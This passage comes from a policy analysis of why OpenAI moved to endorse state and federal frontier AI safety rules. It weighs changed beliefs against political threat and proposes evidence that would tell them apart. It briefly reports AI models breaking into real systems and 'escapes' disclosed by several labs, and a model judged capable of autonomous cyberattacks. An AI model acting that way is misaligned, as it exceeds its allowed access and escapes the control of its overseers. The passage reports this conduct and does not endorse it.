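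The contrast is sharpest for OpenAI. In November 2025 Leading the Future chose congressional candidate Alex Bores as its first target. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, which Lehane's September statement listed among the laws OpenAI had supported. The money for the campaign was Brockman's own, and he may disagree with the company's policy staff. OpenAI's endorsement would look insincere if the company had paid. The Next Web suggests the two positions are compatible if OpenAI and Brockman object to some state rules but not all.

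The campaign against Bores began six months before OpenAI endorsed SB 315, so Brockman's views could have changed by then. The Florida pledge is better evidence of a continuing conflict, though a governor's race involves many issues besides frontier safety. The most useful evidence would be a new donation in late 2026 or 2027 for or against a legislator whose main AI proposal was a frontier rule.

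### Did OpenAI come to see AI as more dangerous?

The strongest alternative to these strategic accounts is that OpenAI's leaders came to believe AI was more dangerous, and they had good reason to. By September 2026 the company's agents could do some research tasks that would take skilled people several days. OpenAI had judged that its coming Astra model might carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and had paused some internal work on the model until security improved. The Hugging Face incident had shown that OpenAI's models could already break into real systems.

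OpenAI's own conduct gives this account some support. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI said tightening security for the training and evaluation of its models had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Companies have an incentive to exaggerate such costs, but delaying valuable models just to improve an image would be expensive. Lehane also wrote that OpenAI should put safety first if meeting certain safety standards required slowing progress.

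A change in OpenAI's beliefs explains its request to toughen SB 53 better than corrosive capture does, because corrosive capture predicts that companies will ask for fewer duties, and OpenAI asked for more. Such a change could also explain why OpenAI supported federal audits when Congress was unlikely to require them.

The timing fits this explanation less well. OpenAI endorsed SB 315 in May, two months before the Hugging Face incident, so the incident can't have caused the endorsement. Growing capabilities or earlier warnings inside the company might have. But in April, OpenAI had backed SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass deaths. Public criticism of that bill seems a more likely explanation for such a large change than anything OpenAI's leaders could have learned about AI in a month.

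OpenAI's requests were also selective. Three days before it asked California for more monitoring, it objected to Massachusetts's plan for frequent outside reviews. Someone newly worried about AI could still prefer monitoring to those reviews, for instance because of the delays OpenAI had warned about. But OpenAI could carry out the monitoring itself, whereas outsiders would control the reviews.

Besides changing beliefs, the incident increased the threat of regulation. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reports that several such incidents had prompted calls for tighter regulation. OpenAI had also already paid for better monitoring, so a law requiring it would cost the company less to obey. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that makes AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposed rules could create a "moat" by burdening newer developers. He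 also thought the protections might be necessary, and both could be true. The revenue threshold in SB 53 would limit the effect on startups unless lawmakers extended the new duties to them.

OpenAI's request to California, the September call for national rules and the support for federal audits all came within four weeks and may be parts of one campaign, which would make them weaker evidence than they look. Suppose changed beliefs and a changed threat start out as equally likely explanations, and the request to California was 60% likely under the first and 40% likely under the second. The request then raises the probability of changed beliefs to 60%. If the other two actions were separate pieces of evidence of the same strength, the probability would rise to 77%. If all three were parts of one campaign, they would count as little more than one piece of evidence, and the probability would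 stay close to 60%.

### Evidence that would separate changed beliefs from a changed threat

The clearest evidence would be internal records like the NAM minutes that Broockman used. If OpenAI's executives discussed a greater danger and decided to seek regulation before they discussed its political prospects, that would be evidence that their beliefs had changed. If they first discussed which bills they could no longer stop, that would be evidence that the threat of regulation had changed. Lawsuits or government investigations may eventually make such records public.

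Until then, researchers can look for cases in which only one of the two causes changes:

| Event | If beliefs changed | If the threat changed |
|---|---|---|
| A governor vetoes a frontier rule, or its supporters lose an election | OpenAI keeps asking for the rule | OpenAI goes quiet or opposes the next version |
| A serious incident stays private | OpenAI asks for stricter rules anyway | OpenAI's position stays the same |
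| A state with no frontier bill considers AI policy | OpenAI proposes one | OpenAI stays silent |
| Lawmakers offer to remove a costly safety duty | OpenAI asks them to keep it | OpenAI accepts the offer |

SB 315's audits provide another test because they don't start until January 2028. Before then, OpenAI could ask Illinois for a delay or a weaker requirement, or seek a federal law that displaces the Illinois one. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, Illinois will accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its own only if that standard requires audits at least as rigorous. But Congress could override that condition. If OpenAI came to see AI as more dangerous, it should defend the audits even when it has a realistic chance to avoid them.

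Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes soon after OpenAI did. If such incidents change what companies believe, Meta should also have become more favourable to frontier rules. Meta has not publicly endorsed any such rules so far, but this is only weak evidence against the idea, because its leaders may have drawn different lessons or changed their minds without saying so.

### A small and tangled record

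Researchers can make such comparisons for very few companies. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that SB 53 covers about five to eight companies, and OpenAI is the only one documented to have moved from opposing frontier rules to endorsing them while bills were pending. Because there are eight explanations and only one clear change of side to explain, a researcher can nearly always find an explanation that fits.

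Public positions may also misrepresent what a company does in private. A company that endorses a bill may still ask legislators to weaken it. Transformer's account of the SB 53 fight suggests that much of the opposition took place in a senator's office, where outsiders could not record it.

The main possible causes of company support for AI laws changed together in 2026. Models became more capable, incidents became public, states passed more laws, compliance became cheaper and OpenAI prepared to sell shares. More endorsements from the same months would therefore do little to show which causes mattered. Evidence from a period when models kept improving but the political threat fell would be much more informative.
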